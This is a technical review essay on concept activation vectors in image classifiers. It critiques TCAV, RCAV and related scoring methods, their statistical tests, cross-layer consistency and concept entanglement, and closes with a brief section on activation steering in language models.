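The curves show much less about Kim and colleagues' original score, which uses logits. A class's probability can rise while its logit falls, so Martin's plots don't show how many logit slopes were positive at t = 5 or t = 20.

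### Later work that follows the push

No later study seems to have recomputed the TCAV score step by step along a CAV. This would take little compute, since 150 pictures and 20 step sizes would require 3,000 gradients and no new training.

The closest is Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, propose as a replacement for the local score. Their complaint is that a high S could go with a rise in the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. ICS instead adds up the slope along a path from a baseline to the picture's activation. One of their baselines is a − λv, the activation with some of the concept taken away, and then the path runs exactly along the CAV:

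ICS = hₖ(a) − hₖ(a − λv)

Here h can be a probability. ICS totals the local score S along the path, so positive and negative scores can cancel. If S were −0.02 over the first half of the path and 0.02 over the second, ICS would be zero, just as it would be if the concept had no effect on the network's output.

Schrouff and colleagues show that a consistent sign can accompany a negligible effect. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with bar colour unrelated to the answer. The network classified every test picture correctly, yet colour was significant under TCAV in two of the three layers. ICS, with a black picture as the baseline, was close to zero for colour and about 50% or −50% for orientation. The path from that baseline doesn't follow the CAV, so the experiment supports measuring the size of an effect but doesn't test how S behaves during a push.

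*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024), which applies concept scores to predictions of socioeconomic outcomes, also collects gradients along a line, but the line runs from a baseline image to the input rather than along the concept vector.

The procedure of Abid and colleagues computes the necessary slopes. After each step, it takes a new gradient at the pushed activation, and the part of that gradient along a CAV is the local score for the correct class, up to a scaling factor. The method uses these values to choose its next step and doesn't turn them into a TCAV score. A TCAV score based on logits wouldn't be informative here, because the method pushes activations in the penultimate layer of ResNet18, a smaller image classifier. Only a linear layer remains before the logits, so the score would stay the same however far the activations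 were pushed.

Other papers draw on this work in different ways. *ConEx* (2026), a method for producing concept-based saliency maps, cites Martin's thesis for its difference-of-means vector. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) uses the change in output after a finite push along the concept vector as its importance score.

### One striped vector among many

All of these results are for a fixed CAV. When Martin drew new negative examples and new training subsets for the same concept, class and layer, the TCAV score averaged 0.48 over 100 CAVs, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The score of 0.97 came from a CAV that scored unusually high. Ten random CAVs averaged 0.56 for zebras at this layer, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so even 0.97 is only about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean.

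Smooth curves along one vector are no evidence that the analyst has the right vector. *Concept activation vectors* warns that S and the TCAV score may depend strongly on which vector the analyst uses, and a push along v doesn't test that choice. If v were reversed, the short curves would be just as smooth, but 146 of the 150 zebra probabilities would start by falling. With a striped CAV whose TCAV score was 0.2, one standard deviation below Martin's average, the zebra probability would start by falling for four zebra pictures in five.

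## Scoring a concept by a finite step instead of a gradient

Martin's curves show the class probability at every distance along the concept vector, while TCAV uses only the slope at the start. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau and colleagues introduced RCAV (Robust Concept Activation Vectors), which instead moves every activation by the same finite step and measures how much the probability changes. They also made altered images to measure a concept's true effect, and RCAV matched those effects much better than TCAV did. They attribute this to the network being non-linear, which makes a gradient unreliable for all but the smallest changes. Their results with different step sizes suggest this is only part of the explanation.

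### Scores for one picture and for a class

For a picture x with activation a, RCAV's score for class k is the change in probability after a push of size t:

R(x) = pₖ(a + tv) − pₖ(a)

The step size t is the same for every picture and defaults to 10 in the code released with the paper. The score for a class is the fraction of its pictures for which R is positive.

R adds up the slope of the probability over the whole push. When t is very small, R divided by t nearly equals Martin's S, and the class score nearly equals his version of TCAV. With a larger t, the two methods can disagree. For some of Martin's zebra pictures, the probability fell slightly before it rose. TCAV counts these pictures as negative, while RCAV counts them as positive if the step is long enough for the probability to end above where it started.

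But the analyst now has to choose the step size t, and that choice can change the sign of R. In the earlier example, the zebra logit starts at 6, peaks after two units of push and returns to 6 after four. If the other logits stay constant, R is positive for a step of 3 and negative for a step of 5. RCAV's class score is also still a count of votes, so Schnoor and colleagues' objection to TCAV's votes applies to it too.

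The scores for single pictures keep their size, and they are useful in their own right. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), which develops statistical tests for concept importance, gives an example in which the concept "fishing" may not matter for the dog breed English springer as a whole, but matters for a picture of a springer standing in water.

### Pictures with a known effect

To check such scores, Pfau and colleagues changed the concept in the pictures themselves, ran the whole network on both versions of each, and took the difference in class probability as the concept's true effect.

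One of their datasets starts from CAMELYON16, a public collection of microscope slides of lymph-node tissue for training software to detect the spread of breast cancer. The researchers biased the contrast of the images so that a network could use contrast instead of the tissue to make its prediction. They could then alter an image's contrast and see how much the prediction changed.

The other dataset starts from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. The code fills each garment with a texture. T-shirts and shirts get different textures, spirals for one and zigzags for the other, and the remaining eight classes share dots and stripes. Texture is useful to a network trained on these pictures because T-shirts and shirts have similar outlines.

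The test then goes as follows:

1. Take a T-shirt and make a second version whose texture is 90% its own and 10% a shirt texture.
2. Run the network on both versions. The change in the probability of "shirt" is the true effect for this picture.
3. Train a CAV on 250 pictures with shirt textures and 250 with T-shirt textures, drawn from all ten kinds of garment.
4. Push the activation of the original T-shirt along this CAV with a step size of 10, and record the change in the probability of "shirt". This is R.
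5. Repeat for all the T-shirts set aside for validation, roughly 1,000, and compare the order of the scores with the order of the true effects.

This is a sensible design, although the "true effect" is specific to one alteration. Mixing in 50% of the texture might affect some pictures more and others less, which could change their order.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) had already tested concept scores against interventions. It compared TCAV with true effects on three datasets whose generating process the researchers controlled, including one of coloured digits. Pfau and colleagues' claim to have made the first benchmarks of this kind is therefore too strong.

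### How well the scores match the true effects

The main measure is Kendall's rank correlation. It is the share of picture pairs that the score and the true effect put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.85 therefore means that about 92% of pairs are in the right order. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, which is a correlation of 0. The researchers also report AUROC, which measures how well scores separate two groups. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

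| Test | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Slides, rank correlation | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Slides, pairs in the right order | 92% | 45% |
| Slides, AUROC | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Clothing, pairs in the right order | 64% | 53% |
| Clothing, AUROC | 0.77 | 0.51 |

RCAV orders the slides very well. Its result for clothing is much weaker, since 64% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28. TCAV is close to chance throughout. On the slides, one of its two measures is above chance and the other below, about what one would expect from scores that carry almost no information.

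Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to score classes, so Pfau and colleagues had to choose a TCAV score for single pictures. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* uses the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient of the logit. This is S divided by the length of the gradient, so a picture whose logit responds strongly can get the same score as one whose logit barely responds.

Another oddity in the released code is that it computes the cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, so the pictures most sensitive to the concept get the lowest scores. Pfau and colleagues don't say whether this version produced the published figures. If it did, the TCAV results need to be reversed, from 45% to 55% on the slides and from 53% to 47% on the clothing. TCAV would still be near chance in both cases, so the main comparison would hardly change.

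### Is non-linearity the reason?

According to Pfau and colleagues, TCAV does badly because a gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to an activation. A real change in contrast or texture moves the activation some distance, and in a non-linear network the gradient at the starting point may be a poor predictor of the output at the end point.

Their comparison of layers fits this. TCAV did better at deeper layers, where it reached 68 to 70%, and a deeper layer has fewer non-linear operations between it and the output. But the network may also represent the concept more cleanly there, which would help TCAV for a different reason. (If the code's reversed scores lie behind these figures, they become 30 to 32%, and TCAV gets worse with depth instead of better.)

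The more revealing results come from changing the step size:

| Step size t | RCAV's accuracy on single pictures |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 91% |

Accuracy rises by 13 points as the step grows from 0.1 to 10, so non-linearity seems to matter somewhat. If every probability changed in a straight line, the pictures would keep the same order at every step size and accuracy wouldn't change. Rounding errors may account for a little of the rise, because the probabilities barely change over a step of 0.1.

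But scoring with a step of 0.1 is almost the same as using the gradient. In the clothing experiment the activation has about 110,000 numbers, so a push of length 0.1 changes a typical one by 0.0003. Over such a short distance, R is very nearly the slope of the probability times 0.1. RCAV still gets 81%, far above TCAV's near-chance results and well above the results from its best layers. The average effect also grew in proportion to the step size up to 10, as it would if the probabilities changed almost linearly. The code plots the clothing results for a step of 10 on an axis from −0.001 to 0.012, which suggests that even this push moved the probability of "shirt" by only about one percentage point.

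RCAV does much better than the TCAV score used here, even though both are close to gradients. RCAV measures a change in probability and keeps its size, whereas the TCAV score measures the slope of a logit and discards the gradient's length. The true effect is also a change in probability, so much of RCAV's advantage may come from measuring the same quantity as the benchmark rather than from taking a finite step. This is an inference from the step-size results and the code, and Pfau and colleagues don't draw it.

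An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose three T-shirts start with different probabilities of "shirt", only two classes matter, and the rival logit stays constant. Let altering the picture raise the logit by exactly the slope that the gradient reports, and let all three gradients have the same length:

| T-shirt | Probability of "shirt" | Slope of the logit | True change in probability | R for a step of 0.1 |
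|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.0027 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |

The logit slope predicts the change in the logit perfectly, but it ranks all three pictures in the wrong order because the benchmark compares probabilities. RCAV ranks them correctly. The logit slope leaves out the factor pₖ(1 − pₖ) from the softmax formula, which is 0.25 for A and about 0.01 for C.

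In the same example, RCAV could do well without measuring texture. Suppose the analyst used a vector that was unrelated to texture and raised every picture's logit at the same rate. R would then depend only on the starting probability, but it would still put A, B and C in the right order. The code would catch this by repeating the comparison with CAVs trained on shuffled labels and computing how often they match the true effects at least as well as the real CAV does.

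*CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark that measures true concept effects with pairs of texts written by people, also has to deal with the mismatch between logits and probabilities. It uses the size of TCAV's derivative instead of its sign, but its true effects are differences in probability. To put the two on a similar scale, it passes the derivative through the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh preserves the order of its inputs, A, B and C would still be ranked backwards.

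There is also more than one version of TCAV. PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the documentation of a software version of the score, notes that the official TCAV code differentiates the cross-entropy loss, −log pₖ, while the original paper differentiates the logit. Apart from a minus sign, the slope of this loss is the slope of the probability divided by the probability, so counting its signs gives the same answer as counting them for probabilities. The sizes are different again, at 0.10 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.40 for C in the example above, and still in the wrong order.

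A fairer comparison would rank the pictures by the slope of the probability along v, at the same layer and with the slope's size kept. If the inference above is right, this score should reach about 81%, as RCAV does with a step of 0.1, and the remaining 13 points would come from the finite step. That gain might be larger in other networks, because the code trains the clothing network with mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels and tends to make a network respond more linearly between pictures.

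The fall to 91% at a step of 100 is less surprising, because a large enough step gives every picture the same winning class, as the sky pictures showed. If that class is the target, its probability approaches 1 and R approaches 1 − pₖ(a), which depends only on the picture's starting probability for that class.

### A stricter test for chance results

Pfau and colleagues also replaced TCAV's t-test of the average score against 0.5. Kim and colleagues had made that test a little stricter by halving the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses. But an average's difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant even when it is tiny.

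Suppose the scores from 500 CAVs for a concept average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard error of the average is 0.28/√500, or about 0.0125, so 0.55 is four standard errors above 0.5. The p-value is below 0.0001, and the concept passes the significance test with or without the correction. Using more CAVs would lower the p-value further without making the concept more important.

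The permutation test compares the score of one real CAV with the scores of CAVs that ought to be meaningless. The analyst pools the concept and negative examples, shuffles the labels, trains a CAV on the shuffled data and computes its score for the class. After repeating this, 500 times by default in the code, the p-value is

p = (number of shuffled CAVs with |score − 0.5| ≥ |real score − 0.5|) / 500

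Retraining more often now makes the p-value more precise but doesn't push it towards zero. If the shuffled scores are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.32, as for Martin's random CAVs, about 88% of them are at least as far from 0.5 as 0.55 is. The concept therefore fails the test. Martin's score of 0.97 for stripes would most likely fail too, with a p-value of about 0.14.

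The researchers then tried both tests on class and concept pairs that they took to be unrelated, and counted how often each combination declared the concept significant:

| Score | t-test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 100% | 60% |
| RCAV | 93% | 13% |

The finite step alone changes little, since RCAV with the old test still finds a significant effect in 93% of cases. The new test accounts for most of the difference, and it affects RCAV far more than TCAV.

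Part of that last gap may be an artefact of how the released code computes p-values. The code counts a shuffled RCAV score against the concept if it is at least as extreme as the real one, but counts a shuffled TCAV score only if it is strictly more extreme. TCAV scores of exactly 0 or 1 are common in some layers, and no score can be more extreme. If the real CAV scores 1 and 200 of the 500 shuffled CAVs score 0 or 1, the RCAV rule gives a p-value of 0.4 and the TCAV rule gives zero. If the published results came from this code, TCAV's 60% is probably too high.

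The 13% is also uncertain because the controls were only two class and concept pairs, and neither had a measured true effect. The researchers assumed that the concepts didn't matter, but networks sometimes rely on things nobody expected, so a "false positive" could be a correct finding. The percentages could also come from as few as 15 tests (15, 9, 14 and 2 of them significant). Even if those tests were independent, 2 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, and repeated tests of the same two pairs are not independent.

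A more basic limit of the test is that a small p-value doesn't quite show that the class depends on the concept. A CAV trained on shuffled labels points in a more or less arbitrary direction, while a CAV for contrast points in a direction along which real activations vary. The network could respond differently to the two kinds of direction for reasons unrelated to the class.

Later methods try to control errors across a whole list of concepts. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected concepts that are unimportant. With a limit of 10%, an analyst who gets a list of 20 concepts should expect about two to be wrong. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* controls the same rate and the chance of a false positive in each test, for single pictures as well as whole populations. Neither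 method uses a finite step, so they offer another way to avoid false positives but don't test whether RCAV's step is a good idea.

### Later tests

Most of the evidence for RCAV still comes from the original experiments. *FastCAV* (2025), which speeds up computing CAVs, briefly cites RCAV as work that makes CAVs more robust to variation in the data. The slide experiment, where RCAV did best, is harder to repeat because the repository contains the code for the clothing pictures but lists the altered slides as still to be uploaded.

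*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) later tested TCAV against known concept sensitivity on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, and traced the error to a different source, the CAV. A CAV taken from a linear classifier's weights can pick up noise unrelated to the concept. For pictures showing the concept "wing", this noise outweighed the signal in VGG16, an older image classifier, and made the concept's sensitivity negative when it should have been positive. RCAV also gets its vectors from a linear classifier, so a longer step along a noisy vector would carry the same noise further.

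### Does the concept shift every picture the same way?

RCAV adds the same vector to every activation, which makes sense only if the concept shifts all activations in roughly the same direction. For example, more contrast would have to change the activations for dense and sparse tissue in roughly the same way. Pfau and colleagues examined this assumption with a rank-one analysis.

Each row of a matrix D is the shift that the concept causes in one picture. If all the shifts point along one line, every row is a multiple of a single vector, and D has rank one. In practice they won't line up exactly, so the analysis compares D with the closest rank-one matrix, D₁. If the residual D − D₁ is small, one direction describes the concept well for all the pictures.

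With two pictures and two numbers per activation, shifts of (3, 0) and (1, 0) leave no residual, because the second is a third of the first and so both lie along the same direction. Shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 3) leave a large residual, because the best single direction can account for only half of their total squared length.

The formula in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* gives the residual, for which lower is better, but the paper describes higher values as better. The researchers may have meant the share that the rank-one matrix explains. The published values are hard to use until someone settles which quantity they represent.

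Shifts of exactly rank one still wouldn't fully justify adding the same vector v to every picture. Shifts of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have rank one because they lie on the same line, but they point in opposite directions. Adding v to both pictures would therefore imitate the concept in one and its removal in the other.

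## When a push moves more than the concept

A push along the striped CAV is meant to add stripes, but it may also change other things, because training a CAV only ensures that v separates most striped pictures from other pictures in one layer. Many directions do that, and some of them also change the shape, background or position of things in the picture. A score computed along such a direction can correctly measure the direction's effect but misstate the importance of stripes. Researchers have looked for this problem by comparing CAVs from different layers, by comparing concepts that often occur together, and by checking which parts of a picture a CAV responds to.

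### The same concept in two layers

An analyst can train a striped CAV in any layer, and the shared label suggests that all these vectors represent the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues turn this into a condition that one can test. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, so that a₂ = f(a₁). The CAVs v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

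Pushing at the earlier layer and running the network up to the later layer must give the same activation as pushing at the later layer. The two pushes then have the same effect on every output.

The condition is strict, because the early push has to shift the later activation by the same v₂ whatever the picture. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f has the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b, with g(a + v₁) = g(a)

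where M is a matrix, b is a constant and g repeats itself after every step of v₁. There is also a quick way to see this. Choose any M for which Mv₁ = v₂, and f(a) − Ma then has the same value at a and at a + v₁. A purely linear f qualifies, since a constant g repeats after any step. A non-linear f would need a pattern that repeats at exactly the length and direction of the CAV, and nothing in training encourages that.

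The condition can fail with a single ReLU neuron. Suppose the early push raises the neuron's input by 1. The output rises by 1 if the input was 3, by 0.6 if it was −0.4, and not at all if it was −3, so no single v₂ can match all three changes.

Exact consistency is too much to expect, so the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. Nicolson and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides of the condition, using pushes of 1% of the average activation length in each layer. They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and a small network trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset they built for the purpose. In the standard version of Elements, each picture contains four objects, which vary across six colours, five shapes and three textures. The classes are combinations such as "striped squares". Because the researchers decide which combinations occur,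 they know which concepts define each class.

The ordinary CAV in the later layer matched the early push better than CAVs trained on random pictures did, so the CAVs from the two layers have something in common. A vector optimised to match the early push did better still, but it also left an error. The best single v₂ is roughly the average of the shifts that the early push causes, so the remaining error reflects how much those shifts vary from picture to picture. (RCAV's rank-one analysis tests for the same kind of variation in the shifts that a real change of concept causes.) Tuning the length of the later push didn't reduce the error much.

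As a result, TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. In the Elements network, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers behind the CAVs were more than 93% accurate in both. The negative result makes more sense, because a cross takes up a place that a square could have had. In ResNet-50, "striped" raised the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

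To find out how common this is, the researchers defined a layer consistency score. It is 1 if the TCAV scores from all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The score averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 concept-class pairs in ResNet-50, where they compared eight layers. If each of eight layers fell on a random side, the average would be 0.27, so the layers usually agree. But 23% of the Elements pairs and 14% of the ResNet-50 pairs scored 0.5 or less, which with eight layers means that at least two fell on the opposite side from the rest.

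Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated pictures to match the "car" CAV, early layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. A push towards "car" in an early layer may therefore add little more than box-like shapes. They recommend computing CAVs in several layers instead of one.

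### Making the layers agree

*GCAV* (2025) tries to remove the disagreement by merging the CAVs from all layers into one. An autoencoder for each layer first converts that layer's CAVs to a common size. Contrastive learning then aligns the vectors across layers, and an attention-based network merges them into a single global vector. A decoder turns the global vector back into a CAV for each layer, and the analyst computes the TCAV scores from these CAVs.

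The scores vary less between layers afterwards, but the method's loss directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores. Another part of the loss keeps the decoded CAVs close to the originals. When the researchers left out this second part, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores no longer contained any information about the concept.

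Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, instead measure how much the layers already agree. They compare each layer with the penultimate one, where only a linear map remains before the logits. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out because S is the same there for every picture. Aslam and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the score is always 0 or 1 and an analyst can get it from one dot product between v and the class's weights, without running any pictures of the class through the network. They propose using this score in place of those from the last few layers.

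Agreement is one minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores. It exceeded 0.75 in 45 of 60 comparisons with difference-of-means CAVs, and in 35 of 60 with support vector machines. The comparisons covered five layers in each of three image classifiers on four datasets.

Some of this agreement is guaranteed. In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, only an averaging step separates the last convolutional block from the penultimate layer. Averaging is linear, so it maps the difference of means in the convolutional block exactly onto the difference of means in the penultimate layer, and the same examples must give the same score in both layers.

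The ImageNet results, which cover only stripes and a few animal classes, are less encouraging. In ResNet-50, agreement fell from 1.00 at the last block to 0.24 four blocks earlier. With support vector machines, it fell from 0.95 to 0.44. Agreement is 0.5 when the penultimate score is 1 and an earlier layer has a neutral score of 0.5, so 0.24 means the layers' scores mostly conflict. This fits the sudden change for stripes that Nicolson and colleagues found in the late layers of the same kind of network. The penultimate layer is a poor substitute for layers more than a block or two away, at least for stripes in ResNet-50.

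### Concepts that occur together

The examples for one concept often contain another. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for "red" entangled with "triangle" if pictures of triangles lie further along it than pictures without them:

a⁺ · v(red) > a⁻ · v(red)

Here a⁺ is the activation of any triangle example and a⁻ is the activation of any negative example. Real activations overlap too much to satisfy this condition for every pair of examples, so the researchers compare CAVs by cosine similarity instead.

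They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was, and the two CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept trained with different random pictures.

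Even a small overlap can have a large effect on the TCAV score. Suppose that red and triangle have perpendicular directions in a layer, and that the logit for "striped triangles" has a slope of 1 along triangle but doesn't depend on red. If the estimated red CAV is 0.95 parts red and 0.31 parts triangle, it is only 18 degrees from the true red direction. But S is 0.31 for every picture, so the TCAV score for red is 1.

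Something like this may have happened in the second version of Elements, where red got a high score for "striped triangles" that it didn't get in the first. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles and so probably doesn't use red. But a network that used red as a shortcut would also make no mistakes, because every red striped object in that version is a triangle. Testing the network on a red striped square would help show whether it uses red.

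Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's CAVs. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours had negative similarities, so pushing towards red also meant pushing away from green and blue. The effect was weaker with six colours than with three, so it may be small for natural photographs, whose concepts rarely form small, mutually exclusive sets.

A CAV can also encode position. When all the striped examples had their stripes on the left, the CAV's largest entries were on the left of the activation grid. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left got high TCAV scores, while the scores of CAVs for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from random. Even with ordinary examples, each striped CAV in ResNet-50 had its own uneven spatial pattern, which disappeared only in the average over many CAVs.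 A push along any one of these CAVs therefore changes some parts of the grid more than others.

The researchers also tested a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors look for features such as regular or irregular blood vessels. With random skin pictures as negative examples, the classifiers for these features were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using pictures without the feature instead raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%, but then a feature's CAV was often most similar to the CAV for its opposite. For example, the CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and zero or less with the CAV for every other concept.

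The likely reason is that both CAVs were trained with the same negative examples, so both partly represent the presence of visible vessels. Training on irregular vessels against regular ones should remove this shared part, although Nicolson and colleagues didn't try it. They concluded that the scores for these medical concepts can't be interpreted. The problem hadn't been apparent earlier because many of the scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant pictures, as a doctor would expect.

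### Scoring correlated concepts jointly

Checking similarities can reveal entanglement but doesn't measure how much importance belongs to each concept. *ICON decomposition* scores all the concepts together. Its basic quantity is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the outcome the network predicts.

The method finds the direction in the activations that varies most closely with a weighted mix of the concept labels. It removes this direction and looks for the next one, until little shared variation is left. Then it divides the variation along each direction among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the mix. It credits that concept with all the variation it can explain, and each later concept only with what remains. If red matters only because it occurs with triangles, triangle usually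 comes first and little remains for red.

In a skin-cancer experiment, the researchers trained a network on pictures without a certain microscope artefact, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. They then added the artefact to the test pictures, mostly to melanomas. As its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the share of importance ICON gave it stayed below 1%. Using a linear classifier's accuracy as the importance score gave it up to 12%, and two CAV-based scores stayed high and fluctuated.

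A second test used a real network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. This drop is good evidence for ICON's attribution because the retraining didn't depend on ICON's assumptions.

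But ICON gives shared variation to the strongest concept by convention, so if a network uses two correlated concepts, ICON will tend to underrate the weaker one. In the version of Elements where red and triangle always occur together, their labels are identical, so no way of dividing the variation could separate them. ICON also analyzes activations without pushing them, so its scores don't show how the output would change if an analyst added more of a concept.

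### When an accurate classifier learns the background

Photographs of horses usually contain grass, so a classifier can use grass to recognise them. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of a CAV could come from such cues. They trained an ordinary classifier on the ResNet-50 activations of pictures with and without horses, and collected horse-free pictures that it misclassified as showing horses. Then they trained a second classifier to separate these pictures from other horse-free pictures.

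The second classifier recognised horse pictures almost as well as the first, although it was trained without horses. Over 148 kinds of object, such classifiers averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary ones 81%. The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so a push of length 10 along the ordinary CAV also moves an activation, on average, about 6 units along the CAV learned without that object. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

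High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a CAV represents its concept. The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret. The first classifier selected the pictures for the second, so the second would tend to learn the same direction whatever that direction represented. When the classifier mistakes a cow in a meadow for a horse, the cause could be the meadow or the cow's four legs and similar outline.

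A cleaner test keeps the object and replaces the background with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept. Guessing gives 50%:

| How the researchers obtained the CAV | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, random background |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 54% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63% | 59% |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights at every position | 73% | 61% |

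The usual CAVs lose nearly all their accuracy. Part of the loss may come from the pasted pictures looking unnatural, but CAVs fitted to object outlines lose much less. The outline-fitted CAVs start from a lower accuracy, need a hand-drawn outline for every training picture, and tend to pick up textures, such as shiny metal for "car". Using the same weights at every position is easier and slightly improved accuracy on random backgrounds for every kind of CAV tested.

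Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to correct the ordinary CAV by subtracting its component along the CAV learned from false positives. For "car", this made road and vegetation much less prominent in pictures generated to match the vector. But the subtraction could also remove real features of cars if the false positives shared them.

Their most direct test of a push used the concept "dog". Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 117 are dog breeds, and a push towards "dog" should favour them. The researchers took pictures containing dogs, rather than pictures of each class as TCAV normally does, and counted how often a small step along the dog CAV raised each class's output. The step raised the output about 70% of the time for the breeds and close to 50% of the time for most other classes. CAVs from all the training methods gave a similar pattern, and the researchers conclude that the CAVs capture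 the concept to a non-trivial degree.

So a vector that relies heavily on backgrounds can still point partly in the right direction. But the 117 breeds are not independent evidence, because a network probably recognises them by similar features, and one vector can raise or lower most of them together. The result also depended on the layer, and several late layers showed no clear rise for dogs.

If the output is a probability, as the paper states, the scores near 50% for the other classes are less reassuring than they seem. Under softmax, a class gains probability only when the slope of its logit is greater than the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. When the network confidently labels a picture "beagle", that average is close to the slope of the beagle logit. A step that really added "dog" should raise the beagle logit and lower the probability of most non-dog classes,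 putting their scores well below 50%. Scores near 50% might still make sense if many of the dogs were small and the network labelled those pictures as something else.

### Pushes beyond the range of real activations

Even a perfectly aligned CAV becomes unreliable if the push is too long. Real pictures produce activations in only part of the space, and a push in a straight line eventually leaves that part. The network was not trained on activations outside it, which may be one reason the long push towards "sky" ended at "ear" for every picture.

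Nicolson and colleagues limit this by setting the step size to a fixed fraction γ of the average activation length in the layer:

t = γ × average ‖a‖, usually with γ = 0.01

The researchers describe this as keeping the pushed activation within the normal range, but it can't guarantee that.

Length is a poor measure of how much activations vary. Suppose a layer has 100,000 numbers per activation, an average length of 200 and a typical distance of 75 between an activation and the mean. If that variation were spread evenly over all directions, the standard deviation in each would be about 0.24, and the resulting step of 2 would cover more than eight standard deviations. Activations probably vary more along a CAV than along a typical direction. An analyst can check this by projecting real activations onto v and comparing their spread with the step. The cap that Abid and colleagues put on each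 concept follows a similar idea.

ReLU causes another problem, which no step size solves. After a ReLU, every number in an activation is zero or positive, and many are zero. Wherever the CAV has a negative entry at one of those zeros, a push of any length produces a negative number, which no picture could produce. A tiny push makes that number only slightly negative and will usually change the network's response little, but it also provides hardly any information beyond the gradient.

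## Pushes along concept directions in language models

Researchers also push activations in language models, where they usually call it steering. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. It keeps one activation for each position in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that each layer adds its output to this activation instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream. A push adds tv to the sum between two layers, and the later layers run on the result. The sum can contain negative numbers, so a push doesn't create the impossible values it can create after a ReLU.

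Researchers often find a concept's direction by comparing two sets of texts. For gender, the direction can be the mean activation for sentences like "He ran home" minus the mean for sentences like "She ran home". They can also take the direction from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction is called a "feature", and people work out after training which concept it represents, if any, by looking at the texts that activate it.

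The output is a long list of probabilities, so experimenters often summarise its change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of token w before and after the push. KL is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. It measures how much the predictions changed overall, whereas S follows one chosen output.

### Do small pushes do anything?

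Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens of text. The pushes ranged in length from 0 to 101, while two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. Each push added the direction of a randomly selected autoencoder feature that was not already active in the text.

These features changed the predictions more than directions chosen uniformly at random. That is a weak baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so Lee and Heimersheim also used the difference between two artificial activations, generated to match the mean and covariance of real ones. Depending on the autoencoder, features had a larger or smaller effect than these directions. Features from autoencoders that use fewer features per activation had more effect.

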